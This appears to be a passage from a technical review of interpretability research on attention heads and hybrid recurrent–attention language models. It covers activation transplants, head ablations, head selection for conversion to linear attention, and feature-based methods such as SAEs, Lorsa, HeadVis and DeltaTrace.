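Zeng and colleagues tested whether the Address block shapes the reader's query at the last position or the keys of the dictionary tokens. They ran Qwen3.5-9B with and without the block and combined the query from one run with the keys from the other.

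When the query and keys both came from the intact run, the right entry received roughly 230 times as much attention as a typical other entry. Taking the keys from the run without the Address block lowered this to about 120 times, and the right entry still ranked first in every prompt. Taking the query from that run instead lowered it to about four times, and the right entry ranked first in only about half of the prompts. The Address block therefore acts mainly on the query.

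The last token of the prompt does not name the key, so that information has to come from earlier positions. Zeng and colleagues ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the recurrent states of the three Address layers from one run to the other, and let the receiving run process its own last token. This redirected 99% of answers. Copying the states of the Encode block, the states of the block just before Address, or the Address block's input at the last position redirected none. The Address layers' states evidently stored which key the question was about before the model processed the last token.

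In a transformer, an attention head could carry "mango" from the question to the last position, and a later head could read it there through Q-composition. Here, recurrent layers carry it. Ignoring convolutions, gates and normalisation, the contribution of one linear head to the reader's score for dictionary token $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_{m\le i}\tilde A_{im}\;x_m^\top\,\big(W_{OV}^{\text{lin}}\big)^\top\,W_{QK}^{\text{read}}\,x_j$$

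where $i$ is the last position and $\tilde A$ is the linear head's implicit attention matrix. The important term has $m$ at "mango" in the question. We can compute the product of the two circuits from the weights (for a chosen distance, if the reader uses RoPE), but $\tilde A_{im}$ depends on the text between $m$ and $i$. A composition search limited to softmax heads would omit this path entirely.

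### One layer shows nothing, the block shows everything

Zeng and colleagues also repeated both interventions on individual layers of the Address block. The single-layer columns show the layer with the largest effect:

| Model | Redirected: whole block | Redirected: one layer | Accuracy without the block | Accuracy without one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
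| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Granite4.0-1B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

In the Qwen models, transplanting any one layer's output from the other prompt never changes the answer, while transplanting all three almost always does. Redundancy would explain this. Suppose each layer adds 1 to the reader's match with the key in the question. The original key still scores higher, 2 to 1, after one transplant, but the new key scores higher, 3 to 0, after all three.

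The reader's attention shifts before the answer changes. Transplanting layer 18 alone in Qwen3.5-9B moved 10% of the reader's attention to the other prompt's entry, compared with at most 1% before. Researchers who record only whether the answer changes would miss this shift.

Even a whole block can be too small a unit to analyze alone. Granite4.0-7B has two readers, each preceded by its own Address block. Transplanting the first block moved the first reader's attention to the new entry but changed only 3% of answers, because the second reader still had the original query. Transplanting both blocks changed all the answers.

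### Both kinds of layer are necessary

Michalak and Abreu removed attention from hybrid models and kept the recurrent layers, while Zeng and colleagues did the reverse. Retrieval could fail in either case, because the model needs both a query and a way to look it up. The failure of hybrids without attention therefore does not show that attention can retrieve information alone.

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tests how attention and recurrence divide the work in Qwen3.5-4B and in Falcon-H1-3B, a hybrid with attention and Mamba side by side in each layer. Each model read a context, then received a question with only its KV cache or only its recurrent state kept. The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items with the KV cache alone, but their accuracy fell to zero with the recurrent state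 alone.

This is weaker evidence that attention alone retrieves than it first appears, because the models processed the question normally in both cases, so the linear layers could still build a query from it. The linear layers had lost only their memory of the dictionary, and the softmax heads could read the dictionary from the cache.

The same experiment limits what we can infer from an attention pattern, because a head may attend to an instruction, and even retrieve it, without the model following it. When the context told the model to answer in French and only the KV cache was kept, the model could name the requested language but replied in English. With only the recurrent state, it usually replied in the requested language. Afendulev and colleagues then combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer's value came from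 the first context and its language from the second.

Removing every layer of one type is a much coarser test. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) ran it on Qwen3.5-0.8B in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. Perplexity rose from 7.6 to 625 without the six softmax layers and to 268,337 without the 18 linear ones. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) similarly reports that, in Qwen3.5, recurrent layers matter more for language modelling and attention matters more for answering questions by retrieval.

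But Borobia and colleagues also removed layers at random. Average benchmark accuracy was about the same whether they removed the six softmax layers (0.210) or six random layers (0.206). They measured perplexity for five random draws. The four that kept layer 0 averaged only about 350, lower than when the softmax layers were removed. The fifth removed layer 0, and perplexity reached 204,370. Much of the apparent importance of linear layers may therefore come from the first one. Removing a layer in this model also removed its MLP, which Zeng and colleagues left in place.

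### A key that the question does not mention

The Address block could have a simple job in Zeng and colleagues' task, since the question includes the key. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) used questions where the model has to work out the key. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model has to find "Alice" before it can answer "Where is the ball?"

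In one experiment, researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from one story into another. The model would then name a different place depending on whether it looked up Alice again, copied the first story's answer, or went to the row where the first story had placed Alice. Before the last attention layer of Nemotron-H, an Nvidia hybrid, the copied vector acted mainly as a key, so the model favoured Alice's location in the second story. After that layer, the vector carried the first story's answer.

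Attention layers accounted for 95% of this conversion from key to answer, though they are only four of the model's 28 layers that move information between tokens. Changes in the outputs of eight heads reproduced nearly all of the key's effect in Nemotron-H, and 69% to 75% of it in a Granite model. Swapping the outputs of chosen recurrent layers that precede the reader moved part of the lookup from one person to another. It is less clear which recurrent layers carry the key, because swapping the outputs of control layers, which were chosen for contributing almost nothing, also created some of the new lookup.

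Kale and colleagues also found that some hybrids retrieve information through their recurrent layers as well as through attention. In the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, they replaced the memory with one from a prompt in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. This shifted the odds towards Alice's new location in four of seven hybrids, by factors of 1.3 to 2.7. The top answer rarely changed, because the attention layers had already put the original answer well ahead.

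Kale and colleagues found no such lookup in RecurrentGemma-9B, whose memory is a vector updated element by element, with no keys for a query to match. Two of the three models that Michalak and Abreu tested use this design, which makes their finding that recurrent layers could not take over less surprising. The finding may not apply to hybrids with Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet layers.

### Moving an Address block into another model

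Zeng and colleagues next asked whether Qwen and Granite build the query in similar ways. They fitted linear maps between the two models' activations, without changing either model's weights, and replaced the Address block of one with that of the other:

| Donor → receiver | Block removed | Linear projection instead | Donor's block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite4.0-1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
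| Granite4.0-1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite4.0-7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Granite4.0-7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

In the last row, Zeng and colleagues read the answer directly after layer 19 so that later readers could not compensate. The intact model scored only 0.75 in this setup, and the transfer largely failed. The other three transfers worked well but failed when they switched off the donor block's recurrent part, so the fitted maps were not doing the task by themselves.

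The successful transfers show that a Gated DeltaNet block and a Mamba-2 block can serve the same function for a softmax reader. But the task is narrow because all the keys come from a list of 22 words, so the maps may need to carry little more than which of those words the question contains.

### Larger models spread the query over more blocks

Among six Qwen3.5 models, the larger ones have more Address blocks. For the two models tested in most detail, the accuracies and redirection rates match their averages over three prompt formats.

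| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy without them | Answers redirected by transplanting them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In models up to 9B, one block steers three readers because the first reader influences the later ones. In the two largest models, this influence is weaker and different blocks steer different readers, so no single block can redirect the answer. A single-block experiment designed on the 9B model would therefore find no such effect in the 27B model.

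The 27B model is also the clearest example of how ablation can mislead. Removing all five Address blocks leaves its accuracy at 1.00, but transplanting them changes 98% of its answers. The 35B model's accuracy falls to 0.34 without these blocks, so size alone does not predict how much removing them hurts a model. The 35B model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so its design may matter as much as its size.

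### Choosing heads to keep

If a few softmax heads do most of the lookup, we should be able to keep those and convert the others to linear attention. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HydraHead* on Qwen3-1.7B, a GQA model with 28 layers and 16 query heads per layer. Their method is a practical test of head scores, because keeping the wrong heads should produce a model that retrieves badly.

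They scored each query head separately:

1. They took prompts with a hidden item, such as a number, and made a second version of each with a different item of the same length.
2. They replaced one head's output with its value from the second version, and held the outputs of later attention layers fixed so that other heads could not compensate.
3. They measured the drop in the logit difference between the right and wrong items, as a share of the full difference between the two prompts. A score of 1 means that changing this head alone is as bad as changing the whole prompt.
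4. They used path patching to find earlier heads that matter because they feed the high-scoring ones.
5. They gave each head the larger of its two scores, reduced the scores of heads that mattered on only some of the tests, and averaged the result with a similar score for general ability.

This intervention changes one query head at a time, so it avoids the confusion between query heads and KV heads that affected the Qwen2.5 ablations. On retrieval, only 29 of the 448 heads scored at least 0.01, and 407 scored below 0.005. The important heads were scattered over many layers. When Tan and colleagues knocked out the few highest-scoring heads in the original model, retrieval collapsed, while knocking out the same number of random heads did far less damage.

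They then converted the remaining heads to Gated DeltaNet and retrained the model on about 2.3 billion tokens. The table gives accuracy on retrieval tests from RULER, a long-context benchmark. The multi-key tests are harder because they hide several items.

| Softmax heads kept | How they were chosen | One item, 16K–32K tokens | One item, 64K–256K tokens | Multi-key, 64K–256K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
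| 1 in 4 | At random, anywhere | 59.4 | 33.0 | 5.3 |
| 1 in 4 | At random, equal number per layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 17.4 |
| 1 in 4 | Highest scores within each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 16.0 |
| 1 in 4 | Highest scores anywhere | 98.7 | 81.7 | 25.9 |
| 1 in 8 | Highest scores anywhere | 81.4 | 58.1 | 18.7 |
| 1 in 8 | Highest scores, at least one per layer | 88.7 | 81.0 | 22.9 |

The HydraHead model uses softmax attention in one of every eight heads, with at least one in each layer, and linear attention in the rest. It averaged 54.3% across all the retrieval tests, nearly matching the 55.6% of a hybrid that kept softmax attention in a quarter of its layers and so had twice as many softmax heads. HydraHead did much better on a set of hard reasoning tasks (29.5% against 19.8%).

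Choosing heads by score clearly helps. Keeping the highest-scoring quarter of heads gave 98.7% on the easiest retrieval test, compared with 59.4% for a random quarter. But most of that gain seems to come from how many heads each layer keeps. When every layer had to keep the same number, choosing by score gave only a small gain at shorter lengths and none at longer ones. Tan and colleagues argue that heads, rather than layers, are the natural unit for this kind of design. Testing that would require keeping as many heads in each layer as the best model does, but choosing them at random within the layer. None of their five selection strategies does this.

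The models with one softmax head in eight also show that single-head scores do not add up to a score for a set of heads. These models keep 56 softmax heads, enough to include all 29 that mattered most for retrieval, although the ranking also counts general ability and may have excluded some. Accuracy still fell from 98.7% to 81.4%. Requiring each layer to keep at least one softmax head replaced higher-scoring heads with lower-scoring ones, yet accuracy at the longest lengths rose from 58.1% to 81.0%. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because a model with only one softmax head in ten scored 89.1% on the easiest test, above the 81.4% for one in eight.

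GQA also reduces the memory savings. HydraHead keeps a quarter of its heads but still needs 35% of the original KV cache, presumably because query heads in a group share a KV head.

*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) describes a similar conversion, in which the researchers ranked heads by zeroing them one at a time on a key–value lookup task. They kept ten of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B and replaced the others with recurrent heads. On five retrieval-heavy tasks, this model reached 95% of the original's average score, compared with 49% when they kept no attention heads. Excluding the lookup task used for the ranking, which is one of the five, the figures are about 93% and 66%, so the ten heads still make a large difference. These tasks involve much shorter texts than HydraHead's, which may be why so few heads were enough.

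Neither conversion shows that the retained heads keep their original functions in the new model. Tan and colleagues removed RoPE from the softmax heads, added output gates and retrained the whole model, but ran their knockout test only on the original transformer. The new linear heads might also have taken over building queries, which linear heads do in Qwen3.5. Transplanting their outputs at the last position between two prompts with different questions would test this, and should be done for groups of heads as well as single heads.

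## Is the head still the right unit of analysis?

The head is still a good unit for interventions but often a poor one for describing what a model does. Even in classic MHA, many heads do several unrelated things. Newer designs also make it less clear where one head ends and the next begins, as with KV groups, Mamba-1's single-number channels and the blocks of linear layers that act together in hybrids. Some researchers therefore replace heads with smaller learned units or describe each head through the concepts it responds to. Others trace answers back to input tokens without dividing the layers into heads.

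### Heads with several jobs

The best-known estimate of how many heads have several jobs comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few "features", directions that ideally stand for one concept each. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined end to end before the output matrix. Each feature direction $d$ therefore has one slice $d_k$ per head, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature:

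$$\text{share of head } k = \frac{\lVert d_k\rVert}{\sum_l \lVert d_l\rVert}$$

For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, they took the ten features with the largest share and read the texts that activated them. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks. They also checked head 10.2 without the SAE. Its features suggested that it copies digits and completes web addresses, and ablating it raised the prediction error on both tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer.

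The estimate is rough because people had to judge whether ten features belonged to one task. SAE features are also narrow. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features in one layer of a small model, each predicting one specific token, and someone has to decide whether they all belong to the same task. They surveyed every head only in GPT-2 small, an old MHA model. The method also works under GQA, since it needs only the query heads' outputs, but it does not explain why a head attends where it does.

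Even heads with the same label can behave differently. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. Head 5.5 had an induction score of about 0.7 when a single token matched. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 in that case but above 0.7 when two or more consecutive tokens matched, so a test that used one-token matches and a threshold of 0.3 would have missed it.

Ablations are also harder to interpret when a head has several functions. As Kadem and Zheng point out, ablating such a head disrupts all its functions at once, so the result shows that the head matters but not which function the answer depended on.

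### Retrieval heads that change from token to token

A head's role can also seem to change while a model writes a single answer. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) hid a random identifier in a long text and asked for it. They counted a head as retrieving at a given step if it attended most strongly to a token of the hidden sentence and the model then produced that token. The last column shows how similar the sets of retrieving heads were at neighbouring steps, as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either.

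| Model | Retrieving per step, on average | Retrieving at some step | Similarity between neighbouring steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (GQA) | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B (GQA) | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B (MHA) | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.50 |

Llama-2-13B shows that the changes don't require shared keys and values.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the active heads are not just drawn from a slightly larger fixed pool. In Llama-3.1-8B, the active heads' similarity to the 20 heads that retrieve most often overall was 0.35, and their similarity to the top 100 was only 0.12. But the measure divides by the number of heads in either set, so it had to fall with the longer list. With 13 active heads on average, the similarity to a list of 100 cannot average more than 0.13. The reported 0.12 therefore means that nearly all the active heads were in the top 100, a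 tenth of the model's heads.

Lin and colleagues also masked whichever heads were retrieving at each step. This damaged Llama-3.1-8B's answers much more than masking a similar number of top-ranked or random heads. The comparison favours the changing set because they chose those heads for attending to the token the model was about to produce. A fixed list will always include some heads that are not retrieving at that step.

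A head can follow one rule throughout but retrieve only when the rule's condition is met, as head 5.1 does. The finding is therefore a reason to distrust fixed lists of "retrieval heads", but not to abandon heads as a unit of analysis. Choosing heads afresh at each step also doesn't always improve results. Lin and colleagues used five heads to select which parts of a text a model could see while answering questions. Predicting the best five at each step, instead of using a fixed five, raised the score from 51.0 to 55.9 in Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it from 53.9 to 49.9 in Llama-3.2-3B.

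### Thousands of narrower heads

If heads mix several jobs, one response is to learn smaller units. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a substitute for each attention layer, called low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), to predict the layer's output from its input. Each Lorsa head $u$ reads one direction $w_V^u$ of the residual stream and writes one direction $w_O^u$. Its attention pattern comes from a full-sized QK circuit $g(u)$ that it shares with many other Lorsa heads. At each position, only the $K$ heads with the largest activations $z$ contribute:

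$$z_i^{u} = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}^{g(u)}\,\big(w_V^{u}\cdot x_j\big),\qquad \text{out}_i = \sum_{u\,\in\,\text{top }K} z_i^{u}\, w_O^{u}$$

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original query heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

Llama-3.1-8B uses GQA, but He and colleagues gave every Lorsa QK circuit its own queries and keys. They report that this did no harm, but Lorsa only has to reproduce the layer's output from its input, so it doesn't have to respect the original layer's limits. The original's shared keys don't read most directions of the residual stream, but a Lorsa head could learn to match on one of these if it usually occurs together with a direction the keys do read. Lorsa also has about 13 times as many weights as the layer it replaces.

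Lorsa did reveal functions that would be hard to see in whole heads. When Llama-3.1-8B reads "36+62=", three Lorsa heads respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. In Pythia, He and colleagues found narrower versions of familiar heads, including one that does induction only for the word "you". In tests where a language model explained the units and predicted their activity, Lorsa heads scored about as well as SAE features, doing better in six of 24 comparisons and worse in three, with no clear difference in the rest.

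About half of Pythia's Lorsa heads got at least 90% of their output from one original head, according to the paper's appendix, while the others needed two or more. (The main text puts the share spread over several heads at about 25%.) To He and colleagues, this is evidence of attention superposition, in which a model fits in more functions than it has heads by spreading them over combinations of heads. But the "you" head draws almost equally on two original heads that both do induction, so it may just merge two heads that researchers could understand separately. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) suspect that attention superposition exists but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

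Lorsa's results also give some support for keeping the original heads as units of analysis. Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when it learned its QK circuits freely, and only slightly more, 12.4%, when He and colleagues fixed those circuits to the original ones. Most of what Lorsa adds therefore seems to come from splitting up what heads copy, not from finding new attention patterns.

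Most Lorsa heads were inactive, and early attempts to find pairs that compose through queries or keys failed. This is a serious gap because induction depends on such pairs. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, He and colleagues report clean circuits across layers, but only in a toy transformer. The team has since extended the method to Qwen3-1.7B, another GQA model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes circuit graphs for that model, which combine Lorsa heads with similar sparse units for the MLP layers.

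To apply Lorsa, a researcher has to copy parts of the original model's design. OpenMOSS's documentation, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, recommends using the model's RoPE settings and head dimension, with at least as many QK circuits as the layer has heads. It lists options for QK normalisation but none for sliding windows, learned sinks or recurrent states. One could train a Lorsa layer to imitate a Gated DeltaNet layer, but the Lorsa layer would use softmax attention to reproduce an output that the original computes differently.

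*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides up the model's weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, trained so that each input needs only a few and the others can be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads, even for previous-token behaviour. The method should apply to any architecture, but nobody has shown that large GQA or hybrid models divide up in the same way.

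### Keeping the head but describing it by features

HeadVis, an open-source tool from Anthropic, keeps the original heads. It shows where a head attends across many ordinary texts and explains individual attention scores through features of the residual stream. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had already described a method of this kind. Suppose $x_i \approx \sum_a f_a(i)\,d_a$, where $f_a(i)$ is the strength of feature $a$ at position $i$ and $d_a$ is its direction. Leaving out normalisation, the score then splits into pairs of features:

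$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\; d_a^\top\, W_{QK}\, d_b$$

Under RoPE, $W_{QK}$ depends on the distance between the two tokens. The OV circuit gives a similar sum over pairs of value features and output features.

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to study "fuzzy" induction in Claude Haiku 3.5, where a head matches related items instead of identical tokens. In a poem, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest query feature represents the vowel sound at the end of a line, and the strongest key feature represents a line break after that sound. The OV circuit copies the line break, as in literal induction, so the two kinds of induction differ only in the QK circuit. The usual induction score misses the fuzzy kind because it measures only attention based on repeated tokens.

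Another head in the same model does three things. It connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, joins the parts of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one to help measure line length. The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for these behaviours. But the clusters do not fully describe the behaviours. When Luger and colleagues varied the year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

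It is easy to overcount a head's jobs. One head picks the right option in multiple-choice questions, but on other texts it responds to quite different features, including ones for sentiment and for speakers in a dialogue. These features are almost orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together, as if they all meant "this is the relevant content". Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general job, though a survey that compared only its ten strongest output features might well have counted several.

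This also points to a weakness of Lorsa and SAEs, which give each unit a single output direction. A head that copies any token needs many directions, so these methods split one general copying rule into pieces such as "induction for *you*". An attention head can write unrelated results to different directions, and later layers can separate them without using the output of other heads. So the fact that a head has several functions is not in itself evidence that any of them is spread over several heads.

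The HeadVis case studies all come from Claude Haiku 3.5, whose attention design Anthropic has not published. The public demo also covers every head of Gemma 3 1B, which combines GQA with sliding windows. HeadVis needs a score for each pair of tokens and a trained dictionary of features. A softmax head in a hybrid model provides the score, but in a Gated DeltaNet head the weight on a token also depends on the tokens in between, so pairs of features would not fully explain it. Even for softmax heads, Luger and colleagues have studied only one pair of tokens at a time, which leaves out how different keys compete for attention.

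### Tracing an answer without choosing heads

*DeltaTrace* (October 2026) presents a method for finding which words in a prompt support a given response. The model computes the response's log-probability twice, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen words replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. The method divides the difference, $\Delta F$, into a signed contribution $C_t$ for each replaced token $t$, so that $\sum_t C_t = \Delta F$.

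It does this by working backwards through the model, much as ordinary gradients do, but with slopes that fit the whole change between the two runs. If an operation turns $a$ into $h$, the slope is $\Delta h/\Delta a$ instead of the derivative. For an attention layer, where both the weights $A$ and the values $V$ can change, the rule is

$$\Delta(AV) = \bar A\,\Delta V + \Delta A\,\bar V$$

with bars marking the average of the two runs. Suppose that a token's attention weight is 0.2 in the masked run and 0.8 in the original, while its value goes from 1 to 2. Its contribution to the output rises from 0.2 to 1.6, a change of 1.4. The rule assigns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the value and 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 to the attention weight, which add up exactly. Derivatives taken at the original prompt would give 0.8 and 1.2, a total of 2.0.

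In a Gated DeltaNet layer, both the decay gate $\alpha$ and the old memory $S$ can differ between the original and masked runs. One exact way to split the change in their product uses the original gate and the masked run's memory, $\alpha_{\text{orig}}\,\Delta S + S_{\text{mask}}\,\Delta\alpha$. Another uses the masked run's gate and the original memory. *DeltaTrace* applies each version to the layer's whole sequence of updates, with similar splits for keys, values, queries and write strengths, and averages the results. It therefore credits a token that closes the decay gate for what the token erases, which LaTIM does not do.

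The tests used 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. One test masked the highest-ranked words first and measured how quickly the response became less likely. On Qwen3-8B, a GQA model, DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. On the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, it beat FlashTrace, the only other method tested on that model, on nine tasks. Also on the hybrid, for 48 questions that required several facts, DeltaTrace's top-ranked sentences included every necessary fact 95.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace. FlashTrace did better in the masking test when the prompt required several keys at once.

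The masking test somewhat favours DeltaTrace because it replaces words with the end-of-sequence token that the method uses as its reference. The hybrid results are still useful evidence that one procedure can follow information through both softmax and linear layers. DeltaTrace requires two forward passes and one backward pass.

DeltaTrace needs an exact rule for every operation but no definition of a head. Under GQA, the slopes from all the query heads in a group add up at their shared key and value. Its softmax rule requires attention to cover the same tokens in both runs, so it would need changes for DeepSeek-V3.2, where masking a word can alter which tokens the indexer selects. The published scores show which words mattered, but not which parts of the model used them. However, the backward pass also produces slopes for intermediate activations, so multiplying the slope at each head's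 output by the change in that output could give a contribution per head.

| Method | Unit | Models tested | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorsa | One direction read and one written | Pythia-160M (MHA), Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B (GQA) | The layer's input and output, with matching attention settings |
| HeadVis | Original head, described by pairs of features | Claude Haiku 3.5 (design unpublished), Gemma 3 1B (GQA, sliding windows) | A score for each pair of tokens, and a feature dictionary |
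| DeltaTrace | Input token | Qwen3-8B (GQA), Qwen3.5-9B (hybrid) | A rule for every operation |

### The case for keeping heads

A model's weights determine its heads, so everyone who downloads Llama-3.1-8B gets the same head 24 in layer 17. One team can therefore check another's claim that this head picks out the letter of a multiple-choice answer. But Lorsa heads and SAE features depend on a further round of training, and changing the dictionary size gives different units.

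Testing a head also takes little compute. Zeroing a query head's output takes one extra run and removes a real part of the model. By contrast, He et al. trained Lorsa on 800 million tokens per model, and removing a Lorsa head changes an approximation that misses about a tenth of the variance. The original model may not respond in the same way.

A model has the same heads for every prompt, so researchers can compare a head's behaviour across tasks, as Kissane and colleagues did when they ablated head 10.2 on digits and on web addresses. But each set of DeltaTrace scores applies only to one prompt, one response and one choice of masked words.

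For now, the learned features are most useful for suggesting what a head might do, and the head is most useful for checking the suggestion. To bring the two closer together, Luger and colleagues propose splitting the head with three jobs into three new heads, one for each job, and testing whether their outputs add up to the original's. If this worked, each job would have its own unit, and anyone could check the split against the model's weights.
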